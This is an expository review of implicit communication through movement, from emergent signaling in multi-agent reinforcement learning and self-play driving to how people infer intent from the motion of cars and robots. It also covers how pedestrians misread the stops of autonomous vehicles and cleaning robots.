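The fully trained pursuers averaged 0.375 bits per time step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other teams. In the two-turn example, these figures would mean copying about 84 and 72 percent of the time, though the actual pursuers choose among many headings. The trained team's influence also rose as the pursuers became slower and had to coordinate more closely. At low speeds, its influence was above the average for that chase in nearly 30 percent of time steps, about twice the usual share for the other teams.

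But the greedy pursuers' score also rose slightly at low speeds, although they ignored each other. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination". In one chase at 0.4 of the evader's speed, three greedy pursuers happened to form a triangle for 60 time steps while the evader zigzagged in the middle. Their turns were related because all three were following the same evader. Some of the trained team's 0.375 bits may have the same origin. The comparison with the greedy team suggests that not all of them do, but the measure can't separate these bits from the rest.

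### Signaling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signaling*, which means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, which means that another agent behaves differently because of those messages. They found that agents can signal even when no other agent listens.

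Researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both choose an action at the same time and a table determines their rewards. The table changed every round, and both agents could see it. Before acting, they could exchange messages that did not directly affect the rewards. The agents' messages came to predict their own next actions, as if they were announcing a plan. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so neither agent could benefit from the messages. In the smallest games, the messages the agents sent still predicted their actions about as well, with a mutual information of 0.198 compared with 0.202 before.

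The correlation arose because the same internal layers produced both the message and the action, so the two were related even when the researchers did not train the message part. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. The messages were also redundant, because an agent could predict its partner's action almost as well from the table alone.

An accidental correlation is even more likely with physical movement, since a car that is about to stop has to slow down first.

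Instantaneous coordination takes the receiver's behavior into account, but it can also miss cases where the receiver is responding to the signal. Suppose that on wide roads a car goes when another car reverses and waits when the other stays put, and on narrow roads it does the opposite. Both kinds of road are equally common, and the other car reverses half the time on each. Averaged over all roads, the first car is equally likely to go whether the other reverses or stays put, so the measure is zero even though the first car always responds to what the other does.

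Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend intervening. Their measure, the *causal influence of communication*, holds the situation $o$ fixed, changes the message $m$ and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions $a$ change:

$$\text{CIC} = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\sum_{m,a} p(m \mid o)\,p(a \mid o,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a \mid o,m)}{p(a \mid o)}\right]$$

This gives 1 bit in the road example, because it compares the responses within each kind of road before averaging. Changing the message had practically no effect on the receiver in 89 percent of Lowe and colleagues' smallest games and in nearly all of their largest.

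*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) treats high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening, and therefore for communication. This is a reasonable test for messages, which can affect a receiver only by being received, but it is not sufficient for movement, because movement can also influence a receiver by force.

### Intervening on a movement

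In a simulator, researchers can separate what an agent sees from what physically happens. They could show the receiver a car rolling backward while the car actually stays put, and keep everything else the same. If the receiver then goes more often, it is responding to the appearance of movement, since no extra room has opened up. It may still be responding only to the apparent extra room, so researchers would also need the earlier comparison with a car already standing farther back.

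The false movement should be one the sender could plausibly have made. Lowe and colleagues warn against removing a message channel after training, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, even when the missing messages contained no useful information. Making a car vanish could cause the same problem.

These tests concern the receiver. To learn why the sender moves as it does, researchers could train it again with partners that see a random version of its movements, as Lowe and colleagues did with messages. If the sender still reverses, the reversal doesn't depend on being seen. If it stops reversing, and the original receivers relied on the reversal for information, then the reversal meets both parts of the functional definition.

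Grupen later used a related method on agents that first estimate quantities a person can understand, such as a teammate's position and orientation, and then use those estimates to choose an action. Overwriting an agent's estimates of its teammate lowered the performance of coordinating teams, which distinguished them from teams whose members acted independently. Both agents in one coordinating pair relied heavily on which way the other was facing. This is better evidence of listening than a correlation, but it doesn't show that either agent turned in order to inform the other.

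### Road rules that nobody wrote

Traffic gives agents more reason to communicate than the pursuit game does, because each car has its own destination. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without crashing. Each car gained 1 point for arriving, lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and received small penalties for jerky driving and for the distance remaining. The reward did not include traffic rules. In all but one experiment, the cars could communicate only through movement.

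The cars nevertheless learned to stop at traffic lights, keep to lanes and maintain a safe distance. They also slowed down near pedestrians at a crosswalk. At an intersection copied from a real one, the car that arrived first left first about 85 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of a rule, since a car with a head start would often leave first anyway.

Some of the rules were clearly arbitrary. The cars received the state of a traffic light as a number, not a color, and the researchers had to watch them drive to find out which number had come to mean "stop". On a simulated highway, faster cars ended up in the right lane and slower ones in the left, the reverse of the usual convention in countries that drive on the right. This worked just as well for the cars, but a human driver who followed the usual convention would have been in the wrong lane.

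The rules depended on two conditions, one of which was imperfect perception. Each car sensed its surroundings with simulated laser beams, and the researchers randomly blanked out some of them. Cars with perfect perception drove aggressively and relied less on rules. Cars missing 25 or 50 percent of their beams followed lanes more consistently, though at 75 percent they no longer learned well. A shared rule is more useful to a car that can't see exactly what the others are doing, because it can use the rule to predict their behavior.

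The other condition was traffic density. A car alone at an intersection had no reason to obey the lights. A few cars circled the intersection as if it were a roundabout, while larger groups drove in lanes and obeyed the signals.

In the remaining experiment, Pal and colleagues let each car send one bit to the car behind it, like a turn signal. The messages became more closely correlated with the sender's heading as perception got worse. This doesn't establish that the following cars used the messages, because Lowe and colleagues had found the same kind of correlation even when nobody received them.

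### Larger self-play systems

In self-play driving, copies of one policy usually control all the cars. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained such a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in a system called Gigaflow. The cars learned to take turns when lanes merged, to negotiate intersections without traffic lights and to resolve occasional gridlock. Each car could see its neighbors' positions and speeds but not their destinations or driving styles, which varied from cautious to reckless. Movement was therefore the main evidence of where another car was going and how it would drive, as it is for human drivers. The reward penalized running red lights and stop signs, so the cars did not discover those rules unaided.

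The study didn't test whether cars moved in order to inform each other. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) came closer to testing this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* by changing what the cars could see. They trained a similar policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without rewarding it for yielding at stop lines. In 63 scenarios, they put a car on a main road on a collision course with a car on a side road that had a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of cases the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rules. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scenario.

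Which car went first must therefore have depended on something other than the line, most likely the cars' positions and speeds. It is still unclear whether either car slowed down to inform the other or only to avoid it. The policy also has no memory, so it could respond to a car that was rolling backward at that moment, but a second later it would have no record that the car had reversed.

Pedestrians in the Tartu simulator followed fixed paths, so the cars could not learn how pedestrians react to a car that brakes early. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu et al., 2026) instead trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together. The resulting policy scored 67.5 on 80 difficult driving scenarios, compared with 54.2 for one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. As crowds became denser, the simulated pedestrians also formed groups moving in the same direction, although nothing in the reward encouraged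 this. As with the greedy pursuers, such a pattern can develop without anyone signaling. Chang and colleagues caution that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the simulator and reward don't capture them.

### Receivers trained alongside the senders

In all these studies, training adjusted the receivers to the senders. In the driving simulations, sender and receiver often shared one network, so each car was interpreting the movements of a car with the same policy. If a movement works as a signal under these conditions, such a receiver can learn its meaning, but a person might not infer the same meaning, particularly if it is arbitrary.

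People may not notice the movement. The Tartu cars received the exact positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects ten times a second, and could respond to a change in speed too small for a human driver to see.

Machines from outside the training group can have trouble too. When Sisask and colleagues tested their policy among another simulator's scripted cars, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming toward it. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved. The researchers concluded that the policy relied too heavily on others' cooperation.

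In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) found that four drones from the same training run avoided each other in simulated races without exchanging messages. When one policy raced against copies of itself, however, average race completion fell to about 60 percent, apparently because the drones had learned complementary roles and the four copies all tried to take the same one. Training against more varied opponents made the drones more robust.

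Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work but are "alien" to people. Their self-play cars collided in 1.0 percent of tests among copies of themselves and in 2.7 percent among recorded human traffic. Some of the collisions with recorded traffic happened because recorded drivers couldn't react and hit the car from behind, but the car was at fault in 2.1 percent of tests. A small amount of human driving data reduced the at-fault rate. These tests measure how well a car fits in with what people did when they were recorded, but not how people would respond to it, because a recorded driver follows the same path whether the car reverses, edges forward or stays where it is.

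## How people infer intent from movement

The receivers in those training runs learned over millions of encounters what other machines' movements meant, but a person at a crossroads has to interpret an unfamiliar car using the habits she already has. Researchers have two main accounts of how she does this. In the first, she assumes that the car is acting sensibly and works out which goal would explain its movement. In the second, she watches how far away the car is and how soon it will arrive until she has enough evidence to decide whether to go or stay, without inferring its goal.

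It matters to anyone who designs a robot's movements whether observers look for goals or respond only to distances and times. A robot arm may curve outward to show which cup it is reaching for, but this detour works only if the observer looks for goals.

### Reasoning back to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a robot infer what a driver values from how she drives. In the first account, she does much the same to the robot. Dragan models a person who expects the robot to do roughly what brings it the most reward:

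$$P_H(\mathbf{u}_R \mid x_0, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\hat{R}_R(x_0, \mathbf{u}_R; \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is something she can't see, such as the robot's goal, and $\hat{R}_R$ is her own idea of the robot's reward if it has that goal. Once she has seen the robot move, she updates her belief $b$ by Bayes' rule, as the probing car did with its belief about drivers:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,P_H(\mathbf{u}_R \mid x_0, \theta)$$

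Unlike the driver who merely best-responds to a plan she already knows, this observer learns something from the movement itself.

Suppose a driver thinks an approaching car is equally likely to be yielding or going. She expects a yielding car to brake at this point 90 percent of the time and a going car 10 percent of the time. The car brakes, so her belief that it is yielding becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

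In the crossroads game, she had to be 83 percent sure before going, so this is enough. If she had started only 20 percent sure that the car was yielding, the same braking would have raised her belief to 69 percent, and she would have waited.

The 90 and 10 percent come from the goals she assumes each kind of car has. Under the exponential formula, a 90 percent chance of braking means she thinks a yielding car scores braking about 2.2 points higher than carrying on, since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9. If she is wrong about the car's goals, she can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

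### Watching the gap

*Evidence accumulation* models describe quick choices between two options. In these models, a person adds up noisy impressions over time and decides when the total reaches the threshold for either option. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) applied such a model to drivers turning left across the path of an automated car.

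Nineteen drivers aged 22 to 28 drove in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a large screen. At each intersection they stopped behind a truck, which then pulled away and revealed an automated car 80 meters away in the opposite lane. Nobody was sitting in the car, and the drivers knew it was fully autonomous. It had the right of way and was either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds from the intersection. The drivers could turn in front of it or wait, and pressed a button as soon as they decided to wait.

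A quarter of a second after coming into view, the car either changed speed or carried on as before. In a brief change it gained or lost 4 m/s over one second and returned to its original speed over the next. In a long change it kept accelerating or braking for two seconds and ended up 8 m/s faster or slower. Each driver met every combination of starting time and speed change 20 times, which gave 3,800 decisions. The regression that Zgonnikov and colleagues report implies these effects on the odds of turning first:

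| What the car did | Odds of the driver going, relative to constant speed |
|---|---|
| Long braking | 4.5 times |
| Brief slowing | 1.6 times |
| Brief speeding up | 0.9 times, not distinguishable from no effect |
| Long acceleration | 0.5 times |

Brief slowing had about the same effect as making the initial gap 0.3 seconds longer. Brief speeding up had no clear effect, but given the reported standard error, it could have reduced the odds by as much as a third. An effect as strong as that of slowing is unlikely.

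### The drift-diffusion model

Zgonnikov and colleagues explain these decisions with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which the accumulated evidence $x$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s(t) + \epsilon(t), \qquad s(t) = \alpha\big(\text{TTA}(t) + \beta_d\, d(t) - \theta_{\text{crit}}\big)$$

The drift $s$ is the evidence available at each moment, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. TTA is the *time to arrival*, the time the car would take to reach the intersection at its current speed, and $d$ is its distance. The evidence favors going if the weighted sum of TTA and $d$ exceeds a critical value, and staying otherwise. The driver goes when $x$ reaches an upper boundary and stays when it reaches a lower one. The equations include no term for the car's intentions.

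In the best version of the model, the distance weight was 0.005 and the critical value was 6.8. For a car 80 meters and 4.5 seconds away, the sum in brackets is 4.5 + 0.4 − 6.8 = −1.9, so the evidence favors staying right from the start. Drivers sometimes go anyway because $x$ starts two-thirds of the way to the upper boundary, and noise can push it across before the contrary evidence builds up. This starting point may reflect the instruction to turn left. It is also consistent with the decision times, since drivers who went decided after roughly 0.6 seconds, about a second sooner than those who stayed.

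The researchers fitted the model without the trials in which the speed change was brief, and it still predicted the pattern in those trials. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about how people judge a gap. It predicted timing less well, overestimating how long drivers took to decide to stay when the car slowed briefly.

Zgonnikov and colleagues also tried adding a separate term for the car's acceleration, but it did not improve the fit. Drivers apparently responded to braking because it changed the time to arrival. If they had taken braking as a sign of yielding, they might have responded more strongly than the gap alone would justify. But the image was fairly crude and the car was far away, so drivers may have been unable to see it braking. Studies of pedestrians have found that acceleration has a separate effect. Zgonnikov and colleagues compared eight versions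 of the drift-diffusion model, none of which infers a goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the drift-diffusion account is better than the Bayesian one.

### Why slowing works better than speeding up

Part of the asymmetry follows from arithmetic, because slowing down changes a car's time to arrival more than speeding up by the same amount. For the car that started 4.5 seconds away, the time to arrival one second into the speed change would have been 3.2 seconds at constant speed. Slowing by 4 m/s raised it by 1.1 seconds, to 4.3, and speeding up by 4 m/s lowered it by less than 0.7 seconds, to 2.6.

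Timing probably contributed too. Slowing has to change the mind of someone who is about to go within 0.6 seconds, and the car spent almost half of that time at its original speed. Someone inclined to stay takes about a second longer to decide, so slowing has more time to affect the decision.

The Bayesian account can also explain the asymmetry. A driver facing a car with the right of way may think it has only a 10 percent chance of yielding. If the car brakes, her estimate rises to 50 percent, with the same likelihoods as before. Equally strong evidence that the car will not yield lowers her estimate only to about 1 percent, which doesn't change her decision to wait.

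Whatever the cause, a planner that assumed speeding up and slowing down have equal and opposite effects would overestimate its ability to make a driver wait. The car might speed up briefly to go first, and the driver might still turn across its path when it is moving faster than before. Long acceleration did make people wait more often, but a car can hardly gain 8 m/s at every intersection. Brief speed changes are therefore better suited to letting a driver go first than to making them wait.

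Slowing briefly is a doubtful way to offer to yield, because the car soon returns to its original speed, when a driver who accepted the offer may still be crossing. Zgonnikov and colleagues point out that the maneuver signals yielding and almost immediately contradicts that signal, and they stop short of recommending it. Drivers could press another button when the car's behavior seemed confusing or weird, and they did so slightly more often when the car slowed briefly than when it kept a constant speed.

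### Legible and predictable motion

Roboticists who design movements to be understood have mostly relied on the first account. *Legible motion* is movement deliberately shaped so that an observer infers the goal sooner. In Dragan's formulation, the robot chooses the movement that gives its true goal $\theta^*$ the highest probability in the observer's mind:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}\, b'_H(\theta^*)$$

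An invented example shows why this leads to exaggeration. Two cups stand 50 centimeters in front of a robot hand, one 10 centimeters left of center and the other 10 centimeters right. The observer expects short paths and considers a path $e^{0.5}$ times less likely for each extra centimeter. When the hand has moved 20 centimeters forward, the odds that it is reaching for the right cup are $\exp(0.5\,(d_L - d_R))$, where $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the remaining distances to the left and right cups.

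| Path to the right cup | Hand's position | Distance to right cup | Distance to left cup | Belief in right cup | Total path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 cm right of center | 30.6 cm | 33.1 cm | 78% | 51.0 cm |
| Exaggerated | 12 cm right of center | 30.1 cm | 37.2 cm | 97% | 53.4 cm |

An extra 2.4 centimeters removes most of the doubt. But this objective alone would favor larger and larger detours, because the formula only compares the two cups. A person watching the hand swing far to the right might conclude that it was reaching for neither cup. Dragan reports that people inferred the goal faster when a robot arm exaggerated its reach.

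People also change their movements intentionally to make their goals easier to tell apart, according to *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013). The paper describes a volleyball player who exaggerates a movement so that teammates know where the pass will go, and someone carrying a table who pushes it in a certain direction to show where it should end up. A legible robot changes its movements because its designers put the observer's belief into its objective. Volleyball players also exaggerate to deceive opponents. A robot could produce a feint with the formula above if its designers replaced the true goal with a false one.

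Sometimes the observer knows the goal but not how the robot will go about it. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, describe a household robot that has to chop several vegetables. Someone cooking alongside it knows what it is doing but would like to know which vegetable comes next. They call a plan *t-predictable* to the extent that the first $t$ actions reveal the rest:

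$$\mathcal{P}_t(\mathbf{a}) = P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

Here $S$ is the starting state, $G$ the known goal and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ the sequence of actions. A legible robot conveys a fixed goal, but this planner can also change the later part of the plan to make that part easier to guess. In one layout with five targets, the shortest route started at target 5 and left several sensible orders for the other four. Starting at target 1 was less efficient but made it obvious that 2, 3, 4 and 5 would follow.

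Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 people, who watched robots that had to visit five or six targets. Participants saw none, one or two of the moves, then predicted the order of the remaining targets. One robot took the shortest route, and the other two planned routes meant to be predictable after one move or after two. People who had seen one move were best at predicting the robot that planned for one. People who had seen two moves predicted both of these robots better than the one taking the shortest route. The model's predicted chance of a correct guess correlated closely with how often people guessed correctly (r = 0.87).

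In a second study, 14 people steered a small remote-controlled robot that had to reach the last three of five targets before a larger autonomous robot did. They succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot was predictable after one move than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the predictable robot.

This is strong evidence that people can predict a machine by assuming it acts efficiently. However, the online participants had first practiced finding the quickest routes themselves and could take their time over each prediction. To be predictable, the robot that planned for two moves began with choices that looked irrational, and some participants complained about its "weird starting points" even though those moves helped them guess the rest.

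### What people read into timing

Observers draw conclusions from how fast a robot moves, whether or not anyone intended them to. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people a robot arm carrying a cup to a handover point. The path was always the same, but the arm moved fast or slowly, with or without a pause. Pausing made the robot seem less confident, less competent and less natural, but had no detectable effect on how heavy the cup seemed. Moving faster made the robot seem more confident and the cup seem lighter.

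When people judged the cup's weight from the arm's speed, they were explaining a machine's behavior as they would a person's, even though the arm did not need to move more slowly with a heavier cup.

Zhou and colleagues model these judgments with the same Bayesian rule. The observer assumes that the robot chose its timing to keep some cost low, and asks which hidden state would make that timing sensible. For weight, the cost is

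$$C = k\,T_N + m \sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert$$

where $T_N$ is the duration, $m$ the mass of the load, $v_i$ the speed of the hand at each step and $k$ the importance of finishing quickly. With a large $m$, speed is expensive, so a slow movement suggests a heavy load. For confidence, the observer assumes that the robot can see better when it moves slowly or stops. A robot that pauses must then need more information.

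The models' predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for confidence and 0.93 for weight. These figures overstate how well the models predict ratings, because there were only eight timings and the researchers had tuned the models to fit them. Still, the same tuning on random data gave average correlations of only 0.3 and 0.18, so the models do capture a real pattern in the ratings. Zhou and colleagues left open whether a robot that optimized its timing with these models would give the intended impression.

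Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, designed movements to express particular states. Animated arms approached an object in four ways, and 55 viewers chose from six answers for each. The arm that moved in directly looked confident to 47 of them. One that turned from side to side as it approached looked curious to 29, one that kept pausing and backing off looked hesitant to 34, and one that suddenly recoiled and shivered looked fearful to 38. The intended answer was always the most common, but 13 viewers thought the curious arm was hesitant and 14 thought the hesitant arm was fearful. Viewers saw all four animations together, which made the differences easier to notice than they would be for someone working beside a single robot.

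Bector and colleagues then varied one feature at a time. Of the viewers who saw a difference, 46 found the arm with the shorter pause more confident, and 2 found the arm with the longer pause more confident. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results for a different arm.

### Planners with a model of the observer

Recent planners no longer leave communication to chance. They predict how a person will respond to what she sees and choose movements accordingly.

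Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, built one for a car approaching a pedestrian who wants to cross. The modeled pedestrian belongs to the second account. Once a second, she has some probability $\alpha_k$ of deciding to cross, which depends on the time gap and on how fast that gap is changing. The chance that she has crossed by step $m$ is

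$$P(\text{crossed}) = 1 - \prod_{k=0}^{m} (1 - \alpha_k)$$

If she had a 30 percent chance of crossing at each decision, the chance that she would have crossed after three decisions would be 66 percent. A brief touch of the brakes can therefore end before it has much effect.

A yielding car can be hard to read because the time gap can keep shrinking while it brakes. At constant speed, the gap shrinks by one second every second. If the car brakes steadily to stop exactly at the crossing, the gap still shrinks by half a second every second until the car has almost stopped. To make the gap grow, the car has to brake harder than safety requires. This extra braking fits the functional definition of a signal fairly well, because the planner adds it for its effect on the pedestrian.

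The planner compares many possible trajectories by the car's comfort and progress and the pedestrian's expected waiting time. In three simulated examples, the car approached at 10 m/s:

- From 30 meters away, it drove on, because the pedestrian was unlikely to cross in front of it anyway.
- From 40 meters away, it braked hard enough to widen the gap.
- From 90 meters away, it sped up slightly, because she would probably cross without any encouragement.

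The car signaled most when it was willing to yield but the gap alone didn't make this clear. Amann and colleagues based the pedestrian model on earlier experiments but tested the planner only in simulation, so it is unknown whether real pedestrians would respond this way.

*Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) used the first account and tested it with people. A person and a mobile robot held opposite ends of a light stick and had to carry it past an obstacle without agreeing aloud on which side to pass. The robot used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each side from both partners' movements, and treated the result as the person's belief. Its planner penalized the entropy of that belief, so it preferred movements that made the choice of side clear early.

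Each of 24 people did three trials with the communicating robot and three with each of two others. The team succeeded in 98.6 percent of trials with the communicating robot, 88.9 percent with a robot that used the same planner without the entropy penalty, and 51.4 percent with a robot that followed paths learned from human demonstrations. Successful trials with the last robot were faster, but people rated the communicating robot as the most competent and fluent partner.

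The second of these robots is the useful comparison because it differed only in lacking the penalty. Removing the penalty raised the number of failures from one to eight out of 72. With the penalty, the pair turned aside sooner and took a wider path around the obstacle. The person may have inferred from this which way to go, but the movement also kept the stick farther from the obstacle and moved the end she was holding. The robot calculated the entropy, and nobody measured what the person believed.

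Li and colleagues' lane-change model, which assumes that drivers reason only a few steps ahead, also uses a Bayesian observer. It measures how clearly a movement expresses a preference by how far it shifts the observer's belief:

$$D_{KL}\big[P(\theta \mid \zeta)\,\|\,P_0(\theta)\big] = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \zeta)\,\log_2\frac{P(\theta \mid \zeta)}{P_0(\theta)}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the movement and $P_0$ is the belief before it. The braking that raised a driver's belief from 50 to 90 percent would score about 0.53 bits. In mandatory lane changes, the model's advantage over a version without communication fell from 20 to about 15 percent on parts of the recordings it had not trained on.

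When Li and colleagues fitted the model to individual drivers, the weight on expressing oneself clearly was slightly negative on average. Lane-changing drivers apparently do not behave much like the volleyball player, possibly because the other driver may not want to cooperate. In one recorded case, the model predicted that a driver in the target lane might speed up to block the lane change. A machine that always made its intentions as clear as possible would therefore behave less like a human driver, though it would be easier to read.

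Li and colleagues also had ten people drive in pairs in a simulator and rate how clearly they had expressed themselves. Their ratings rose with the model's measure only in its lower range, and that trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### How to tell the two accounts apart

The two accounts are mathematically similar. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so someone who updates her belief repeatedly is also accumulating evidence. In the earlier example, each sign of braking adds about 2.2 to the log-odds that the car is yielding, so two independent signs would raise her confidence from 50 to almost 99 percent. The accounts differ mainly in whether the evidence concerns the car's goal or only the gap.

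The existing evidence comes from quite different tasks. People who predict a robot's route or rate its confidence have time to think and are asked to interpret its movement. Drivers turning left decide in a second or two, and nobody asks them to interpret what the other car is doing. People may well both react quickly to movement and interpret the intent behind it. Amann and colleagues cite studies in which pedestrians first decide whether to cross based on the time gap, and those who don't take the gap cross later only if the car clearly yields.

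A direct test would keep the car's movement the same but give it another explanation. Suppose the car slows just before a speed bump. A driver who reasons about goals knows that a car that doesn't intend to yield would slow there too. If she starts out thinking the car is 50 percent likely to yield, and that it would brake 90 percent of the time whether or not it was yielding, then seeing it brake leaves her estimate at 50 percent and she waits. A driver who responds only to distance and time to arrival goes as readily as if there were no bump.

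Researchers could also tell people something new about the car, such as that it never yields to turning traffic. This test is weaker because the drift-diffusion model can account for such knowledge by starting farther from the "go" boundary. But moving the starting point mainly affects the quickest decisions, while knowledge that changes how people interpret braking should also affect slower ones.

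A third test would use movements that barely affect the gap. A car could drift toward the edge of its lane at constant speed, as drivers sometimes do to let others pass. If people then went more often, the gap model could not explain the increase.

The accounts differ most over the reversing car. In the fitted drift-diffusion model, an extra meter of distance has the same effect as an extra 0.005 seconds of time to arrival, which is practically nothing. A stationary car also has no finite time to arrival, so taken literally, the model predicts that a driver would cross in front of any car that had stopped. It was built for approaching cars and is of little use for explaining a standoff at a four-way stop. A driver who reasons about goals could infer from a reversal of a few centimeters that the other car is not about to go, provided she believes that cars about to go hardly ever roll backward.

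## When people misread the action, and what helps

A *misreading* occurs when a person draws a false conclusion from an agent's action about its state or its next move. This can happen without faulty reasoning. A driver who concludes that a reversing car is not about to go relies on what she knows about other cars, and this one may be different. She may never have considered the true explanation, or she may have been looking elsewhere while the car was signaling. She may know what the car will do but expect it too early or too late. She may also attribute behavior caused by the machine's limitations to a motive that a human driver would have had. Adding a light or a spoken message corrects only some of these mistakes.

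### Leaving out the true explanation

In the earlier example with two possibilities, a driver who saw a car brake went from 50 to 90 percent sure that it was yielding. Real cars also brake for other reasons. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the curb, and an approaching car may be yielding to her (40 percent), going (40 percent), or slowing for something like a pothole before driving on (20 percent). She then sees the car brake.

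| What the car is doing | Odds beforehand | Chance that it brakes | Product | Belief after braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 62% |
| Going | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 7% |
| Braking for another reason | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 31% |

The products add up to 0.58, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If her payoffs are those of the crossroads game, she has to be 83 percent sure that the car is yielding before she goes, and she is less sure than that, so she waits.

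A pedestrian who doesn't think of potholes starts out believing the vehicle is equally likely to yield or keep going. The same braking makes her 90 percent sure it will yield, so she steps out. She expects stepping out to be worth 0.8 to her on average, but it is actually worth about −2.6.

Watching the braking for longer would not help, because a car slowing for a pothole brakes the same way as one that is yielding. More braking rules out the cars that are going, but the odds of yielding versus slowing for a pothole stay at two to one. So even a pedestrian who considers all three possibilities can't be more than 67 percent confident, from braking alone, that the car is yielding. A third explanation can make braking insufficient even if it is rare. If yielding and going remain equally likely, this happens once more than about 4 percent of cars have another reason to brake.

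To get from 62 to 83 percent, she needs another sign at least three times as likely from a yielding car as from the others. A complete stop may not be enough, though it seems an obvious candidate, because machines also stop for reasons unrelated to the people watching.

### Stops that look like offers

Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed two models of cleaning robot at work in a large European airport for *Walking with Robots* (2026). In one recording, a couple and a mother with a child were crossing a hall when a robot stopped in their path. If it had kept moving, it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived. They stopped too, and nobody moved for a few seconds. Then the couple went around one side of the robot and the mother and child went around the other. Almost at once, the robot started again and drove into the mother and child's new path. The mother had to pull the child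 along, nearly at a run, to get past.

The passengers treated the stop as a chance to go first, but Brown and colleagues conclude that the robot was not yielding. People crossing a hall rarely stop suddenly without a visible cause, so the passengers had little reason to consider other explanations.

In another recording, three people stood in line at an airport café, and a robot headed for the gap between the first and the second. The man in front stepped forward, and the two women behind him moved back. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side, and the second person made more room. The robot's steering wheel then spun all the way right and all the way left, and the robot went around the far side of the line, where the third person had to get out of its way. The customers had apparently taken its approach as a request to pass, although there was nothing behind them except the counter.

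Self-driving cars cause the same confusion. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown reports that the cars his group recorded most often responded to unusual situations by halting, even when another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone stood slightly out of place. Engineers treat stopping as the safe response to uncertainty, but to someone outside, a car that has stopped because its software found no acceptable plan looks just like a car that is yielding to them. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, Hannah Pelikan argues that interaction between people has no "time-out mode", so a machine can't pause without others drawing conclusions from it.

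These recordings show that such misreadings happen, but not how often. The airport researchers picked out 40 moments that seemed noteworthy or typical from six hours of video, and transcribed 22 short clips. They inferred what passengers thought from the passengers' movements and gaze, without interviewing them. They wanted to find design problems, and say explicitly that they were not evaluating the robots.

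### Right about the goal, wrong about the moment

A family of four stands at the curb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no crosswalk. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. Instead, it stops next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts too, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology on behalf of the car.

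The scene comes from a 2023 study by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The researchers analyzed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while trying out self-driving cars. Brown says the scene is similar to the main problem they found, which was that the cars could not tell when to yield or when someone was yielding to them.

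The car had probably stopped because of the family, so they were right to think it was waiting for them. Each second it stood still gave them more reason to believe this, since a human driver who waits 11 seconds almost certainly means to let people cross. But if the car's software was predicting whether they would cross, the longer they waited, the more evidence it had that they would not, particularly after they had waved the car on. So the family and the car may have had the most reason to move at the same moment.

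The video doesn't show whether this explanation is correct. The car may have stopped only because people were standing close to the road, in which case the family misread the stop as an offer. The car's logs could show why it stopped, but outside researchers seldom have access to them. Companies treat their cars' performance on the road as a trade secret, which is partly why University of Copenhagen researchers turned to YouTube. People may also be more likely to upload videos of awkward moments.

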